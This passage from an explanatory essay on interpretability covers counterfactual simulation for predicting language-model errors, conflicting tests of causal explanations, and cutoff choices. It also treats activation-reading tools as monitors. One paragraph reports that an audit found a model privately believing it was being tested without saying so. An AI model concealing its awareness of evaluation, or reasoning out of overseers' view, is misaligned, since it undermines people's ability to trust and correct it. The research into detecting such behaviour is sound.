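Many failures in trained networks resemble B's more than A's. When Li and colleagues sorted inputs into buckets, they found a pattern in the failures in all three experiments, such as failures on questions about the middle of a list. Three experiments are too few to show how common such patterns are, but they are a good reason to look at the failures before deciding that an error rate is tolerable.

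### Predicting mistakes with a partial explanation

The best evidence that imperfect explanations are useful comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to predict whether a language model's answer was right without knowing the right answer. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. For each task, they also changed the prompts in two ways that lowered the model's accuracy, such as adding typos or translating names into another language.

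Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions:

1. Find the part of the model that holds an important variable, using prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and record the activation of that part.
3. Copy the activation into runs on several of the prompts known to be answered correctly.
4. Check how consistently the model then gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

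If the copied activation works consistently, the model has probably computed the variable properly on the new prompt, so its answer to that prompt is more likely to be right. In one task, for example, the model must decide whether a price lies between two others. An unfamiliar currency format shouldn't affect the answer, but it might stop the model from making the comparison in its usual way.

Huang and colleagues compared this with methods that don't rely on an explanation. Some used the model's confidence in its answer, and others trained a classifier on activations, such as those at the last word of the prompt. The table gives results for five of the ten changes. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

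| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Counterfactual simulation | Best method without an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price comparison, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
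| Following an instruction, rephrased | 97% → 92% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The gains were largest on the first two tasks in the table, whose mechanisms researchers understand well. The multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the explanation describes only the process of choosing an option, which is common to all of them. Counterfactual simulation still did slightly better than the model's confidence when the prompts had distracting text, but slightly worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions (0.79 versus 0.81).

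Some of the success also depends on knowing how to read the answers. The figures for prices and instructions come from a version that extracts the answer from the model's text. A version that used only the probabilities of the first few words scored 0.62 and 0.66 on these tasks, no better than the methods without an explanation.

This use tolerates some failures of the explanation, because an explanation that held equally well whether the model was right or wrong would be useless for finding wrong answers. Huang and colleagues found that sites with a higher IIA were generally better for predicting correctness, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computed their values easily even when its final answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between sites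 with a similar IIA by how well each predicts correctness.

*Inside-Out* (2026) applies a related idea to image models, using their circuits to estimate how well they will perform on new kinds of images. But prediction doesn't require a causal explanation. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to check whether parentheses were balanced, using training examples that fitted more than one rule. Observing the models' attention patterns was enough to predict how they would behave on unfamiliar inputs. So an explanation's usefulness for prediction is only weak evidence that it describes the mechanism correctly.

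### From complete explanations to useful tools

Two research teams have decided not to wait for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to working directly on safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

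One reason is that people can learn less about newer models from the text those models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that inspect activations could reveal some of what the text leaves out. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into words for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

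*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool in which one language model turns an activation into a written description and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. Even so, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers then checked these findings with other methods.

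The tool's errors are tolerable because its descriptions are checked. If only one description in five leads to a real problem, an auditor wastes time on the other four but doesn't believe them. The same tool is much less useful for establishing that a problem is absent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some hidden behavior, and a tool would detect it 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. An alarm would show that the behavior is present, but the absence of an alarm would only lower its probability to about 4%. This is a good reason to use such tools to supplement other safeguards rather than replace them.

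### Tests that disagree

How much error an explanation has also depends on the test. Three methods with similar aims each pass some explanations that another method fails:

- **Interchange interventions**, as scored by IIA, change the algorithm and the network together and compare their outputs.
- **Causal scrubbing** replaces activations only with ones from inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The replacements should therefore make no difference, and the researcher checks whether the network's average performance falls.
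- **Locally consistent abstraction** checks one step at a time. It learns a reading rule for each intermediate variable and tests whether each step in the algorithm matches the corresponding step in the network.

The network that adds three digits illustrates the differences. It stores the sum of the first two digits in one place and the third digit in another.

Suppose the explanation is that both places store all three digits, and that the network takes the third digit from the first place and the other two from the second. This reverses the two roles, but it passes causal scrubbing. Two inputs count as equivalent only if all three digits are the same, so each activation can be replaced only by an identical one. An interchange intervention reveals the mistake. With 1, 3, 5 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, putting the source's activation in the first place should give 6 + 1 + 3 = 10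 according to the explanation, but the network gives 9 + 5 = 14. The explanation also fails the step-by-step test, because nobody can recover three digits from the sum of two.

Suppose a network computes the whole sum twice and outputs the average, but the explanation includes only one copy. Each step in the explanation is correct on ordinary inputs, so it can pass the step-by-step test. If we swap the included copy, the explanation predicts 15, but the network averages 15 with the 9 from the other copy and outputs 12.

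A network that always answers "no" could be explained as first counting the words in the prompt and then answering "no". The word count never affects the output, so this explanation passes both tests that look only at the output, even if the network doesn't count words. It fails the step-by-step test if no reading rule can find the count in the network.

| Mistake in the explanation | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Step-by-step test |
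|---|---|---|---|
| Every part stores the whole input | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| One of two copies is missing | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An invented step has no effect on the output | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Different tests can also give very different errors for the same explanation. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and the explanation is the same simulation with numbers rounded to fewer digits. The error at each step is small, but the rounding differences grow until the two simulations give unrelated positions, so a test of the final output gives a very large error. The explanation is useful for understanding what the network computes, but not for predicting where the pendulum will be after a long time.

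An acceptable score on one test therefore can't serve as a standard for another. The step-by-step test suits someone checking whether the proposed steps exist in the network. Interchange interventions are better for someone who plans to change one of the steps, since a second copy of that step, missing from the explanation, would weaken the change.

### An exact explanation that misleads

An explanation can mislead even when its measured error is zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It copies x1 to a hidden unit, copies the hidden unit to the output, and ignores x2. We consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

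The proposed explanation is that x2 determines the hidden unit, which determines the output. It predicts the hidden unit and the output correctly on both inputs, and when someone sets the hidden unit to 0 or 1. It can count as an exact abstraction by the usual definitions, but it wrongly implies that x2 causes the output. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, but the network outputs 1.

The explanation makes no mistakes on the inputs it is meant to cover, so it is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs on those inputs. But people study mechanisms partly to learn what will happen in new situations, and the explanation would mislead them about that.

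One can also correctly reply that every method has this problem. For any explanation tested on a limited set of inputs, one can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on another. No test on the original inputs can distinguish the two networks, so every conclusion about new inputs needs an assumption about how the network behaves on them. Researchers should therefore state their assumptions. But the choice between x1 and x2 still isn't arbitrary, because anyone who examines this network can see which input it uses.

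A third reply is to attach a condition to the explanation, in this case "x1 and x2 are equal". Networks often learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, so it makes sense to allow explanations that cover only typical inputs. The condition prevents wrong predictions, but the explanation is still wrong about the cause.

Changing x1 and x2 separately solves the puzzle. The explanation leaves x1 unmapped and treats it as irrelevant, so adding noise to unmapped variables, as Méloux and colleagues do, would expose the mistake. This requires testing inputs outside the original set, and whether that is fair to the explanation depends on how it is used. Someone who predicts outputs only while x1 and x2 agree can ignore the result, but someone who tries to change the output through x2 will fail. Khanzadeh and colleagues' digit networks had the same problem on a larger scale,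 because color and size always agreed in the observed images.

### Where the cutoffs come from

Published cutoffs are mostly conventions. Sun and Toneva define an "η-faithful interpretation" as one whose output error is at most η, but neither this definition nor that of an η-approximate abstraction includes a way to choose η. Asiaee's tests certify an IIA of at least 0.90, but the statistical method would work equally well for 0.85 or 0.95. Méloux and colleagues did choose their thresholds to separate valid explanations from invalid ones, but only after seeing the scores.

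Li and colleagues allow a few failing pairs in a bucket, both to keep minor noise from breaking up a large group and to save computation. These reasons justify a cutoff below 1, but not specifically the 0.98 they used in every experiment. They mention 0.9 as an alternative. Repeating the search with several cutoffs would show whether the buckets depend on which one is used.

A cutoff can have a better justification if it comes from the costs of a particular use. Suppose that relying on a correct prediction gains b, and relying on a wrong one costs c. If the explanation is wrong a fraction ε of the time, relying on it pays off on average when

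(1 − ε) × b > ε × c, or equivalently ε < b / (b + c)

A cutoff of 0.90 therefore suits someone who loses nine times as much from a wrong prediction as they gain from a correct one, and a cutoff of 0.98 suits someone who loses 49 times as much. If skipping a check saves a minute but a wrong prediction loses a week of work (2,400 minutes), the explanation has to predict correctly more than 99.95% of the time.

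This calculation assumes that failures are as common in use as in testing and that all failures are equally harmful. For network B, the first assumption would be false if gift cards became more popular, and the second would be false if mistakes about them were especially harmful. The relevant accuracy is that of the predictions someone will rely on. This may differ from the IIA, for example if most of the tested swaps should change nothing.

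When researchers don't know the consequences of an error, they can report results for several cutoffs, as Pîslar and colleagues did. If Pîslar and colleagues had tried only a minimum IIA of 0.8, they would have missed the advantage of combining algorithms.
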